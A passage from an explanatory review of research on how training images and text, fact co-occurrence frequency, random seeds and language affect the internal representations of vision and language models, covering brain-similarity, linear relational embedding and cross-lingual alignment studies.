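All these comparisons use published models, which differ in more than one way. In *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* (2022), Konkle and Alvarez instead trained one architecture, a version of AlexNet, on different sets of images. They trained it without labels, making the representations of five altered copies of an image more similar to each other and less similar to those of other images recently used in training.

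The training sets were ImageNet, another set of object photographs, one of scenes, one of faces, and a mixture of objects, scenes and faces. Konkle and Alvarez trained two networks on the mixture, one with as many images per pass as ImageNet and the other with three times as many.

They compared the networks with brain scans of people looking at two sets of pictures, one of eight items at five orientations each and the other of 72 inanimate objects. For each voxel, they fitted a linear map from the network's activations to its response. They used the predicted responses to calculate how similarly a brain region should represent each pair of pictures, then correlated these similarities with the measured ones.

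Changing the images had little effect. On average, the correlation differed from the ImageNet network's by less than 0.044, with individual differences ranging from a fall of 0.202 to a rise of 0.040. There was plenty of room for better images to help, because for the 72 inanimate objects, networks of this kind explained only about a third of the explainable variation in the most advanced visual region that Konkle and Alvarez tested.

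The exception was the network trained only on faces, which was significantly worse at predicting responses to the rotated items in both higher visual regions. Yet in the most advanced region, it predicted responses to the 72 inanimate objects about as well as the ImageNet network did. The network may have learned enough about shape and surface from close-ups of faces to distinguish a set of household objects. Or the fitted map may have compensated for what the network had not learned, a possibility Konkle and Alvarez raise because fitting also greatly improved the scores of untrained networks.

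In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) made a much bigger change to the images. They trained three networks from scratch with the same architecture, a 300-million-parameter transformer called DINOv3 Large, and the same number of training steps. Each network learned from 10 million images. The first saw everyday images from public Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet, the second saw satellite images, and the third saw microscope images of cells. DINOv3 needs no labels, so the training objective could stay the same for all three.

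They measured similarity to the brain in three ways. The first was the encoding score. The second was whether deeper layers of the network best predicted activity in brain regions further from V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input. The third was whether deeper layers best predicted later brain responses, as measured by magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields many times a second.

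The network trained on everyday images scored highest on all three measures (p < 0.001). Its encoding score was higher in most of the regions tested, from V1 to the prefrontal cortex. This is the cleanest evidence here that the content of the training images affects how well a network predicts the brain. If anything, the flexible fitting makes the result more convincing, because the fitted map could have masked the difference.

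In a separate comparison, Raugel and colleagues varied the size of the model and trained each version on 1.7 billion everyday images:

| DINOv3 model | Parameters | Average encoding score |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

Making the model about fifty times larger raised the score by 0.011. For comparison, training raised the score of an even larger version, with 7 billion parameters, from 0.03 to 0.09. These scores are low partly because they average over many voxels that respond weakly to images. The best-predicted voxel reached 0.45.

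The effects of image type and model size can't be ranked precisely, because Raugel and colleagues graph the scores for the three image types without giving numbers, and they trained the networks for that comparison on far fewer distinct images than those in the size comparison. However, larger models mainly improved predictions for higher-level regions, while training on everyday images improved them for early visual areas as well.

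The networks trained on satellite and cell images still became more brain-like during training, and they partly matched the brain's early visual areas. Raugel and colleagues suggest that simple visual statistics common to all three kinds of image are enough for early representations to start forming. But these statistics were not enough for the satellite and cell networks to match the network trained on everyday images, which predicted even V1 better.

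The everyday network's advantage has two possible explanations. Raugel and colleagues suggest that everyday images resemble what human brains have experienced. But the people in the scanner were also looking at everyday photographs, which resembled only that network's training images. A network that has only seen cells may represent chairs and dogs poorly, regardless of how the brain represents them. Testing all three networks on brain responses to satellite or cell images would help separate the two explanations.

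The experiment also used only one network for each image type, so it does not show how much the scores would vary between repeated runs. 10 million satellite images may contain much less variety than 10 million everyday ones, so the effect could come partly from variety rather than subject matter.

### Dimensions that recur across models

Mahner and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They found that neither architecture nor training data explained how much of each model's representation recurs in other models.

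They began by showing 22,248 THINGS photographs to 162 models and recording the activations of each model's second-to-last layer. For images $i$ and $j$ with activations $z_i$ and $z_j$, they defined a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$S_{ij}=\exp\left(-\gamma\,\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2\right)$$

where $\gamma$, chosen separately for each model, sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. They then looked for a table $W$ that gives each image 50 numbers, none of them negative, such that

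$$S_{ij}\approx\sum_{k=1}^{50}W_{ik}W_{jk}$$

This is called symmetric non-negative matrix factorisation. Each of the 50 columns is a dimension, and two images are similar if they score highly on the same dimensions. Suppose one dimension is high for animals and another for brown things. A brown dog scores 0.8 and 0.3 on them, a white cat 0.7 and 0, and a brown sofa 0 and 0.6. The dog and the cat then have a similarity of $0.8\times0.7=0.56$, and the dog and the sofa have a similarity of $0.3\times0.6=0.18$. Because the numbers can't be negative, each dimension can only add to a similarity, which makes the dimensions easier to interpret.

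A dimension is now just a list of 22,248 numbers, one per photograph, so it can be compared across models with different architectures. For every pair of models, Mahner and colleagues matched the 50 dimensions of one to the 50 of the other, one to one, so as to maximise their total agreement. The universality of dimension $k$ in model $m$ is its average agreement with its partners in the other models:

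$$U(m,k)=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m'\neq m}\cos^2\left(w_{m,k},\,w_{m',\pi(k)}\right)$$

Here $M$ is the number of models, $w_{m,k}$ is the list of numbers for the dimension, and $\pi(k)$ is its partner in model $m'$. If a dimension has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with its partner in one model and 0.3 with its partner in another, its score is $(0.81+0.09)/2=0.45$. Any two lists of non-negative numbers agree to some extent, so the researchers shuffled the images to measure chance agreement and rescaled the scores so that chance agreement equals zero.

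The dimensions' universality ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Two factorisations of the same model agreed only to about 0.84, so that is the practical maximum, and the most universal dimensions reached 64% of it. The most universal dimensions mostly grouped images by what they showed, such as animals or food. People could find no clear meaning in 78% of the least universal ones.

Averaging universality over the 50 dimensions gives one score per model. Architecture had no significant effect on this score among the 64 models trained on ImageNet-1k. It explained an estimated 7% of the variance, but the confidence interval ran up to 29%, so a moderate effect remains possible. Six models trained on ImageNet-21k had about the same score as six trained on ImageNet-1k, but with so few models, this comparison could also have missed a moderate difference.

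The result for the seven CLIP models trained on different web datasets is stronger. Fewer than 1% of random draws of seven models from the full set of 162 had scores that varied as little as theirs. But the CLIP models shared an architecture, an objective and a general kind of data, while the random draws mixed all three. The test suggests that at least one of these factors matters, but it can't show which.

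Other results from the same study show larger effects of training. Mahner and colleagues examined four networks trained with Konkle and Alvarez's method that differed only in their training images. The one trained on faces had a universality of 0.056, compared with 0.102 to 0.106 for those trained on varied images of objects. Among 23 ResNet-50s that learned different tasks from the same images, the type of task explained about 60% of the variance. Universality rose in eight of nine existing models when researchers trained them further to match human similarity judgements.

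### How different were the datasets, and what did each study measure?

Sorting the comparisons by how much the images changed removes most of the apparent conflict:

| Change in training images | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One web dataset to another | Universality | Very similar scores |
| ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k | Universality | No detectable change |
| ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k | Agreement with people, without fitting | 6 to 7 points higher |
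| Varied objects to faces | Universality | Nearly halved |
| Varied objects to faces | Brain prediction | Worse for rotated items, mixed for inanimate objects |
| Everyday images to satellite or cell images | Brain prediction | Worse in most regions |

The web datasets all show dogs, chairs and cars in many settings, while satellite images never show a chair from the side. The training data therefore varied much less across Mahner and colleagues' seven CLIP models than across Raugel and colleagues' three DINOv3 models, so both results can be right.

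The change from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k appears in one row and not in another because of what each row measures. Universality measures how much of a representation other models share, but not which parts they share. Two models could have the same universality score even if one has widely shared dimensions for animals and poorly shared ones for tools, while the other has the reverse. They could still disagree about which of three objects is the odd one out, so equal scores don't mean that the training data left the representation unchanged.

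Universality is also a poor measure of a model's overall geometry. When Mahner and colleagues removed dimensions one at a time, the universal ones contributed no more to the similarities between images than the model-specific ones did. Changing the dataset could therefore alter much of the geometry with little effect on average universality.

Models with higher universality were still better at predicting activity in the visual cortex of macaques (a correlation of 0.74) and human similarity judgements (0.76). One likely reason is that almost all of these models learned from photographs of the everyday world, which monkeys and people also see. If most of the 162 models had trained on satellite images, the dimensions that counted as universal might have been quite different, and a network trained on ImageNet might have had low universality.

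The effect of changing the images may also depend on the architecture. Raugel and colleagues used the same architecture for all three image types, so their experiment can't show whether a convolutional network would lose more or less than a transformer when satellite images replace photographs. The two might differ, because in the earlier experiments with ImageNet and JANuS, changing the dataset helped a ResNet-50 but not a small transformer.

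## How often must a language model see a fact before it represents it linearly?

Counting how often something appears is much easier in text than in images, where a program first has to recognise it. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, and a program can find every passage in that text that names both France and Paris. Researchers can therefore compare how often a fact comes up in training with how the model represents it.

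A fact here consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Miles Davis, "plays the instrument" and trumpet. A model represents this relation linearly if one linear map takes its representation of any musician to its representation of that musician's instrument. A model can name a musician's instrument correctly even if no such map exists.

### Linear relational embeddings

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) looked for these maps in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Suppose the model reads "Miles Davis plays the". Let $s$ be its activations at the last token of the name, at an intermediate layer, and let $o$ be its final-layer activations at the last token of the text, which determine the next token. The layers in between compute $o=F(s,c)$, where $c$ is the surrounding text.

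$F$ is highly nonlinear, but calculus gives a linear approximation to it around any particular subject $s_0$:

$$F(s,c)\approx F(s_0,c)+W(s-s_0)=Ws+b$$

Here $W$ is the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in $o$ changes per small change in each number in $s$, and $b=F(s_0,c)-Ws_0$. For a function of one number, the linear approximation is the tangent to its curve. For example, the tangent to $F(s)=s^2$ at $s_0=3$ is $6s-9$. At $s=3.1$ it gives 9.6, close to the true value of 9.61, but at $s=5$ it gives 21 instead of 25. Any smooth function is nearly linear close to a given point, but it is much more surprising if one approximation works for every musician.

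Hernandez and colleagues averaged $W$ and $b$ over eight examples to find a map for the whole relation, called a linear relational embedding (LRE). They also multiplied $W$ by a constant, because the averaged map underestimated how much $o$ changes from one subject to another.

They tested each LRE in two ways. Faithfulness is how often the LRE and the full model predict the same first token of the answer for new subjects. Causality is how often the LRE can be used to change the model's answer. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, take the final activations $o'$ that it produces for the guitarist Cat Stevens and calculate

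$$\Delta s=W^{-1}(o'-o)$$

They then added $\Delta s$ to the representation of Miles Davis and let the model finish its computation. The edit succeeded if "guitar" became the top prediction. In practice, they used an approximate inverse that ignores the weakest directions of $W$, which would otherwise dominate the edit.

For example, suppose the LRE gives the same instrument as the model for 48 of 60 musicians. Its faithfulness is 48/60, or 80%. If the researchers then try to change the model's answer for each musician to a different instrument and succeed 45 times, its causality is 45/60, or 75%. High causality is harder to reach by accident than high faithfulness. If a partly trained model answers "piano" for almost everyone, an LRE can be very faithful by always predicting "piano".

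Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations involving facts, common sense, grammar and stereotypes, using only examples that the model answered correctly. Faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the relations but very low for others, such as the one between a company and its chief executive. LREs worked much worse on the initial embedding of the subject's name, before the early layers had added information about the subject. The LRE therefore relies on what the model has learned about Miles Davis, not just on his name.

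### Counting facts in the training data

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) compared LREs with the frequency of facts in the training data to find out why only some relations are linear. They used 25 factual relations with 10,488 different subjects and objects. They left out the relation between landmarks and continents because 74% of the answers were Antarctica.

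Merullo and colleagues studied two sizes of OLMo, a family of models whose makers publish the training data and the order in which the models see it. They could therefore reconstruct the training batches, about 2 trillion tokens, and count how often each subject and object appeared in the same training sequence up to each of eight checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. For GPT-J they had only the complete dataset, so they counted co-occurrences within whole documents.

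Causality correlated more strongly with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects co-occurred ($r=0.82$) than with the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59). Average causality exceeded 0.9 when a relation's subject-object pairs co-occurred on average more than about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B.

The stage of training made little difference. Even at the first checkpoint, after 41 billion tokens (about 2% of the total), relations that had passed the threshold were very likely to have good LREs. Some relations below the threshold also had good LREs, so passing it is usually sufficient but not necessary.

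These thresholds are averages over a whole relation, so they don't show how often a model must see any particular fact. An average of 1,000 could come from twenty pairs that each co-occur 1,000 times, or from one pair that co-occurs 20,000 times and nineteen that never do. Co-occurrence is also only a proxy for how often the text states the fact. A passage about a flight from Paris to the south of France counts, even if it never mentions that Paris is the capital. The proxy seems to work less well for common-sense relations, where the correlation with causality was only 0.42 across eight relations.

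A model can answer correctly without a linear representation. When given five examples first, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the causality of that relation was only 44%. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average. At one point in training, the relation between foods and their countries of origin had a higher causality (65%) than accuracy (42%). In the final model, causality and accuracy differed by 11 percentage points or less on average.

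### Estimating frequency from the model

If frequent facts tend to have better linear representations, then the quality of those representations should help predict how often terms appeared in the training data. Merullo and colleagues tested this by training a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate a term's frequency. One version used the language model's accuracy and its confidence in the correct answer. The other also used measures of LRE quality, including faithfulness and causality.

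An estimate counted as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true number, so for a name that appears 1,000 times, anything from 100 to 10,000 was correct. On relations left out of the fitting, the version with LRE measures was right about 70% of the time for object frequency, around 30 percentage points more than the version without them. For subject–object co-occurrence, the version with LRE measures was barely better than guessing the average, even though co-occurrence had the strongest correlation with causality.

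They then fitted the random forest on one model and tested it on another with different training data:

| Estimate | LRE measures | Confidence and accuracy | Guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object frequency, OLMo to GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Object frequency, GPT-J to OLMo | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Co-occurrence, OLMo to GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Co-occurrence, GPT-J to OLMo | 68% | 60% | 67% |

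Researchers can therefore use the method to learn about a dataset they cannot see, but not very precisely. They also need an estimate of the dataset's total size, because Merullo and colleagues scaled the predictions by the number of tokens each model had trained on.

Individual estimates could be far off. "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was her son Prince William and 131 when it was his brother, Prince Harry. Since the true count is the same for both, the estimates partly reflected how well the LRE worked for each son.

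### Frequency in image models

Concept frequency also matters for models trained on captioned images. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied 34 models and five training datasets and counted how often thousands of concepts appeared in both an image and its caption. Zero-shot accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of this frequency. If going from 100 to 1,000 examples of a concept adds 10 points of accuracy, adding another 10 points would take about 10,000 examples in total. The trend remained when they controlled for how similar the test images were to the training images.

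This resembles the language result in that common concepts do better and each further gain takes many more examples. But accuracy and linearity are different measures, and they can differ widely, as the example of stars and constellations shows. Udandarao and colleagues also found a steady trend rather than a frequency at which performance becomes reliably good. The thresholds in the language study depend partly on its causality cut-off of 0.9, and a lower cut-off would probably have given lower thresholds.

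### Why co-occurrence might produce linear geometry

The best-understood examples of linear relations come from word embeddings, which assign each word a single vector based on the words that appear near it. For example, taking the vector for "king", subtracting the vector for "man" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point close to the vector for "queen".

This can follow directly from the statistics of text. Let $M(i,j)=P(i,j)/(P(i)P(j))$, where $P(i,j)$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other. A value of 1 means that they co-occur as often as chance predicts. Suppose that $M$ with the word "dress" is 0.5 for "man", 1.5 for "woman", 0.4 for "king" and 1.2 for "queen". Going from the male word to the female word triples the value in both cases, so

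$$\log 0.4-\log 0.5+\log 1.5=\log 1.2$$

If the same holds for every other context word, and the embeddings reproduce these logarithms, then king − man + woman equals queen. The equation would not hold without the logarithms, because $0.4-0.5+1.5$ is 1.4 rather than 1.2.

In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) derive this pattern from a model in which each word has yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female. Each attribute multiplies the word's co-occurrence probabilities independently of the others, so taking logarithms turns the products into sums. Changing one attribute then shifts the embedding by the same vector, whatever the word's other attributes are. As the model predicts, embeddings built from Wikipedia completed more analogies when they used the logarithm of $M$ instead of $M$.

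An earlier theory makes the role of frequency more explicit. In *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved that, if embeddings fit their corpus perfectly, a relation can be exactly linear only if

$$\log\frac{p(x,y)^2}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

is the same for every pair of words $x$ and $y$ in it. This requires the pairs to have consistent statistics, but not to be common. A relation whose pairs were all equally rare could meet the condition.

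Sampling noise might explain why high co-occurrence counts help anyway. If a pair is expected to co-occur 20 times, the actual count will typically vary by about $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$, or 22%. With 1,000 expected co-occurrences, it will vary by about 3%. Rare pairs may therefore look inconsistent even if their underlying statistics are not. This explanation is speculative, and it doesn't predict the thresholds that Merullo and colleagues found.

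Unlike word embeddings, modern language models represent a word differently depending on its context. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) give a theoretical argument that next-token prediction still encourages linear representations. These can arise from the statistics of the data, through matching log-odds. They can also arise from the solutions that gradient descent tends to find, even when the log-odds do not match. A general tendency towards linearity can't by itself explain why some relations are linear and others are not, a difference that Merullo and colleagues tried to explain by frequency.

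Co-occurrence can also explain more complicated shapes. Language models tend to arrange the months in a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace this to the fact that how often two months co-occur depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. A table of co-occurrences with this property looks the same if every month moves forward by one. The main patterns in such a table, its eigenvectors, are waves. The strongest pair of waves goes through one cycle a year, which gives month $m$ the coordinates

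$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi m}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi m}{12}\right)$$

December is then at (1, 0), March at (0, 1) and June at (−1, 0), and the twelve months form a circle. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. A linear probe can recover the date from a few of these waves, and using more waves makes the estimate more precise.

The proofs apply only to word embeddings, but Karkada and colleagues found similar shapes inside large language models. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies the same approach to hierarchies of concepts, whose words co-occur less the further apart they are in the hierarchy. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) connects a simplified next-token model to the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, which learn stronger patterns in the data first. But with one weighting of the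 errors, the model learns all the patterns at the same time, so the order depends on the objective as well as the data.

### Frequency or something else?

Merullo and colleagues say that they cannot draw causal conclusions, because they did not retrain any models on data with different frequencies. Their three models are also too few to show how the threshold changes with size. OLMo-1B needed about four times as many co-occurrences as OLMo-7B, which suggests that larger models need fewer. But the only other model, GPT-J, was trained on different data, and they counted its co-occurrences with a different method.

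Relations also differ in ways other than frequency. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, tested 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B, a newer model. Faithfulness, the rate at which the LRE agreed with the model, was 87.5% for capital cities but only 7.5% for people's fathers. Co-occurrence was no longer the best predictor of faithfulness across relations, with a correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.57 for object frequency and 0.14 for subject frequency. The two studies are not directly comparable because Rohweder and colleagues measured faithfulness instead of causality, used rank correlations, and counted exact names in whole documents.

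Rohweder and colleagues found a better predictor that does not use the relation. They gave the model a neutral prompt of the form "France is known for" and used an averaged Jacobian to find which words the subject's representation made most likely. They then checked how highly this method ranked the answer to each factual question. The ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. They conclude that a relation is linear largely because its answers are already prominent in the representations of its subjects.

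This explanation could be compatible with the frequency explanation. Paris may be prominent in the model's representation of France because the two appear together so often. In that case, frequency would produce linearity by increasing prominence. The correlation was also lower in the six other models that Rohweder and colleagues tested, ranging from 0.43 to 0.69.

Some of the variation comes from the questions. When a relation has only a few possible answers, an LRE can be faithful without capturing much about each subject. In the data that Rohweder and colleagues used, each continent was the answer for an average of 189 landmarks, while almost every person had a different father. The test also scores only the first token. For 54 of 91 people, the model's answer to which university they attended began with "University", so an LRE could match it without identifying the institution. The model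 also confused the obscure actor Rolf Thommessen with a law firm of the same name. This kind of confusion is less likely with famous subjects, which could make frequent relations look more linear than rare ones.

### Changing the frequencies on purpose

A direct test would change how often pairs co-occur and measure the effect on linearity. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, did this for word embeddings. For the relation between countries and their capitals, they removed every sentence that contained both a country and its capital. They replaced each one with two sentences, one containing the country and the other the capital, so that each word stayed about as common. In a stricter version, they removed every sentence that contained any two words from the relation, such as Lisbon and Germany.

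| Analogies | Original text | Related pairs separated | All words in the relation separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six relations | 51.9% | 43.9% | 42.7% |
| Capitals of the world | 49.4% | 32.7% | 33.6% |
| Family members | 91.1% | 82.0% | 72.9% |

Accuracy fell, but most of the linear structure remained even when no sentence mentioned both members of a pair. The theory of Korchinski and colleagues explains why. The direction from male to female words depends on how they co-occur with thousands of other words, so removing the sentences that contain both "king" and "queen" barely changes the direction.

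Karkada and colleagues found the same with the months. They erased all co-occurrences between months from Wikipedia's word statistics, and the resulting embeddings still placed the months in a circle in the right order. (They left out May, which is also a common verb.) Words such as "ski" and "beach" appear more often with some months than with others. A few highly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but number words, which have no season, were not.

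In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) changed part of OLMo 2's training data and retrained the model from a checkpoint just before that part. They chose facts that the original model had learned during this period and replaced the documents in which a fact's subject and object co-occurred. Accuracy on those facts fell, but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either the subject or the object prevented learning, but this required replacing 17% to 44% of the documents. Moving co-occurrences earlier in training helped the model learn the facts sooner.

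This is good evidence that co-occurrence helps a model learn facts but isn't the only thing that does. But the intervention covered only 150 to 500 training steps, so the model had already seen some of the same pairs together. Nadkarni and colleagues also measured accuracy rather than linearity.

How evenly mentions are spread across entities can matter as well as how many there are. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained small language models to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. In ordinary text, a few countries appear very often and most appear rarely. Models trained on such text at first chose whichever country they had seen more often, which would give France. When the countries appeared about equally often, this phase was much weaker and the models learned the correct comparison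 sooner. Evening out the mentions also changed which passages the models were trained on, so some of the effect may come from the different subject matter. Like the OLMo 2 experiment, this one measured the models' answers, not the geometry of their representations.

Researchers have changed co-occurrence in the training text of both word embeddings and language models, but for language models they have measured only the effect on answers, not on linear structure. They could apply Chiang and colleagues' method to a language model's training text, separating the paired names of one relation without changing how often each name appears, and then compare the causality of the relation's LRE with that in a model trained on the original text. If language models behave like word embeddings, causality would fall only modestly, because much of the evidence that links France to Paris comes from passages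 that mention only one of them. The threshold of 1,000 co-occurrences would then mostly reflect how much related text the model had read.

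## Do language models trained on different texts or languages learn the same things?

Replacing a model's whole training corpus, even with one in another language, is a much larger change than altering how often a few words appear together. An English model and a Chinese model may have no training sentences in common, so any similarity between them must come from the architecture, the objective or something that the two corpora share. But two models trained on the same text also differ, so researchers have to measure that difference first.

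### How much the random seed changes

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, studied Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. They compared five versions of each size that differed only in the random seed, which fixes chance elements of training such as the starting weights. They gave the models the same passages and compared their probabilities for the next token with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

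$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_w p(w)\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

Here $p(w)$ and $q(w)$ are the probabilities that two models give to token $w$. Suppose one model gives "Paris" 0.8 and "Lyon" 0.2, while the other gives each 0.5. The divergence is $0.8\ln1.6+0.2\ln0.4\approx0.19$. It would be zero if the models agreed exactly.

At first, every model gives all tokens roughly equal probability. Between steps 16 and 256 of training, the models become more alike as they all learn how common each word is. They then diverge sharply until about step 2,000, as they begin to use context. After that they slowly become more alike again, and larger models do so faster. The smallest models end up about as different from each other as they were at the start. Each model's predictions improve throughout training, so the models are getting closer to the statistics of the text in different ways.

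The models represented common words, and function words such as "the" and "of", in similar ways. Their representations of nouns, verbs and adjectives were much less similar, and their representations of rare words ended up less alike than before training. This complicates comparisons of corpora, because two corpora are likely to differ most in their rare nouns and names. A model trained on newspapers and one trained on novels might represent "sonata" differently, but two newspaper models with different seeds might differ just as much. A comparison of corpora therefore needs several seeds for each corpus.

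Fehlauer and colleagues measured outputs. The size of the baseline for representations depends on how they are compared. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, retrained a small network on handwritten digits several times. The digits' representations had different positions each time but kept roughly the same distances from each other, as if someone had rotated the whole arrangement. A neuron-by-neuron comparison would show large differences between these networks, while CKA, which ignores rotation, would show almost none.

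### Aligning models of different languages

Much of the research examines one multilingual model, in which several languages use the same weights. Similar representations inside such a model can't show that separate models converge, because the shared weights may cause the similarity. Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, tested the effect of sharing weights in bilingual models. They trained a model on English and Chinese text, taught it in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it in Chinese. It scored 68.3%. Removing all shared vocabulary barely changed the score (67.7%), but giving each language its own embeddings and first six of eight layers reduced it to 34.4%, about chance.

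Wu and colleagues therefore also trained separate models in English, French, German, Russian and Chinese. These were BERTs, transformers that learn by filling in hidden words. To compare two of them, the researchers collected both models' representations of translated sentences in matrices $X$ and $Y$ and looked for the best rotation or reflection from one to the other:

$$W^*=\underset{W^\top W=I}{\arg\min}\ \lVert WX-Y\rVert_F$$

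A rotation can't stretch or bend anything, so it can only work if the two models already arrange the sentences in similar ways. A rotation fitted on 10,000 sentence pairs could retrieve the translations of new sentences, though less well than a system trained on millions of translations. A parser trained on the English model's activations also worked fairly well on rotated activations from another language's model. Recognising names was harder to transfer than grammar.

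The separate models' representations were only slightly less similar, as measured by CKA, than those of the two languages inside a bilingual model. Similarity was higher in early layers than in late ones, and higher for related languages.

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with models that predict the next token. Their main models, Goldfish, have the same architecture and matched amounts of training text, but separate vocabularies and corpora. Over 36 pairs of languages, the average CKA on one set of translated sentences was 0.78 at the last layer, compared with 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the sentences so that they no longer matched. Five larger models built by different research groups gave similar results (0.71 and 0.18). Matching sentences to their translations succeeded 88.7% of the time with a rotation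 and 0.2% without one. A more flexible linear map did worse than the rotation, at 81.4%, probably because it distorted the angles between sentences.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether one model could use another's representation. While the German model read a prompt about the capital of France, they replaced its activations for "Frankreich" with the English model's rotated activations for another country. The probability of the other country's capital rose in 85% of cases. It rose in 98% when the replacement came from the German model itself, and in about 50% when the replacement was random noise with matching statistics. For French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese models, the English replacement worked at least 66% of the time.

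This is much stronger evidence than a similarity score, but the test counts any rise in the new capital's probability as a success, so the German model did not necessarily give that capital as its answer. The researchers also picked the starting layer that worked best for each language, which may have raised the scores.

Shuffled sentences are also a weak baseline, because beating them only shows that two models have something in common. Two models of the same language provide a stricter baseline. Zhou and colleagues found that two such models, trained on different amounts of text, were more alike than models of different languages. Part of that gap may come from the test, because the same-language models read identical sentences while the others read translations. Wu and colleagues used a fairer control, giving a second English model, trained from a different seed, paraphrases made by translating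 the sentences into French and back.

### Comparing through shared anchors

Moschella and colleagues found a way to connect two models without fitting a map. They choose a set of example inputs, called anchors, and describe every other input by its cosine similarity to each of them:

$$r_x=\big(\cos(e_x,e_{a_1}),\ \ldots,\ \cos(e_x,e_{a_m})\big)$$

Here $e_x$ is the model's vector for input $x$, and $e_{a_1}$ to $e_{a_m}$ are its vectors for the $m$ anchors. Rotating the whole space does not change the similarities between these vectors. Suppose an English model gives a review a similarity of 0.9 to "I love it" and 0.1 to "It broke", and a Spanish model gives a Spanish review almost the same similarities to the translated anchors. A classifier trained only on English can then treat the two reviews alike.

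Moschella and colleagues tried this with four existing models, one each for English, Spanish, French and Japanese. They trained a classifier to recognise positive and negative Amazon reviews from the English model's representations, then gave it representations from the others. The scores are F-scores, for which 100 is perfect:

| Language of the reviews | Ordinary representations | Anchors from translated reviews | Anchors from Wikipedia |
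|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.5 | 90.1 | 90.5 |
| Spanish | 43.7 | 82.8 | 78.5 |
| French | 54.4 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| Japanese | 48.7 | 65.7 | 66.3 |

The classifier did little better than guessing on ordinary representations of the other languages, but with anchors it could use most of what it had learned. The lower score for Japanese could reflect the distance between the languages, the quality of the Japanese model, or both, since the four models were not trained to be comparable.

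The method also works within one language. Moschella and colleagues compared two sets of English word embeddings, FastText and Word2Vec, trained on different text. After converting both sets to anchor-based representations, they found that roughly half of a word's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both.

None of these experiments separates the effect of language from the effect of subject matter. Wu and colleagues used Wikipedia, which covers many of the same people, places and events in every language. Models could align because they learned about the same world, because human languages have similar structure, or both. Experiments that vary the overlap between two models' texts test the effect of shared content more directly.

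### The same circuit in English and Chinese

Two models with similar geometry might still process a sentence differently. *The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compares the circuits, or sets of components that carry out a task together, in two models with the same architecture and number of parameters. One is GPT-2 small, trained on English, and the other is a distilled version of CPM, trained on Chinese.

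The task was to finish a short text in which Susan and Mary go to a bar and Susan hands a drink to someone, where the right completion is "Mary". Earlier work had found that GPT-2 completes such texts using several kinds of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Some heads detect that "Susan" appears twice, others stop later heads from attending to "Susan", and the last group copies the remaining name, "Mary". Zhang and colleagues identified the important heads by replacing a head's output with what it produced for a slightly different sentence and measuring how much the answer changed.

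They found nearly the same circuit in the Chinese model. The main difference was in how each model suppresses a name. GPT-2 has heads that take input from the heads that block "Susan" and then make the names less likely as outputs. The Chinese model has a head that takes input directly from the duplicate detectors and suppresses the repeated name.

That difference may have nothing to do with Chinese. Other researchers had already found heads of the second kind in Pythia, which was trained mostly on English. The experiment also used only one model per language, so we can't tell whether a second English model would differ from GPT-2 just as much. GPT-2 was also better at the task, preferring the right name 99.5% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the Chinese model. The similarity of the main steps is still striking, although English and Chinese express this task in almost the same way and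 there may be few simple ways to solve it.

### Where grammar forces a difference

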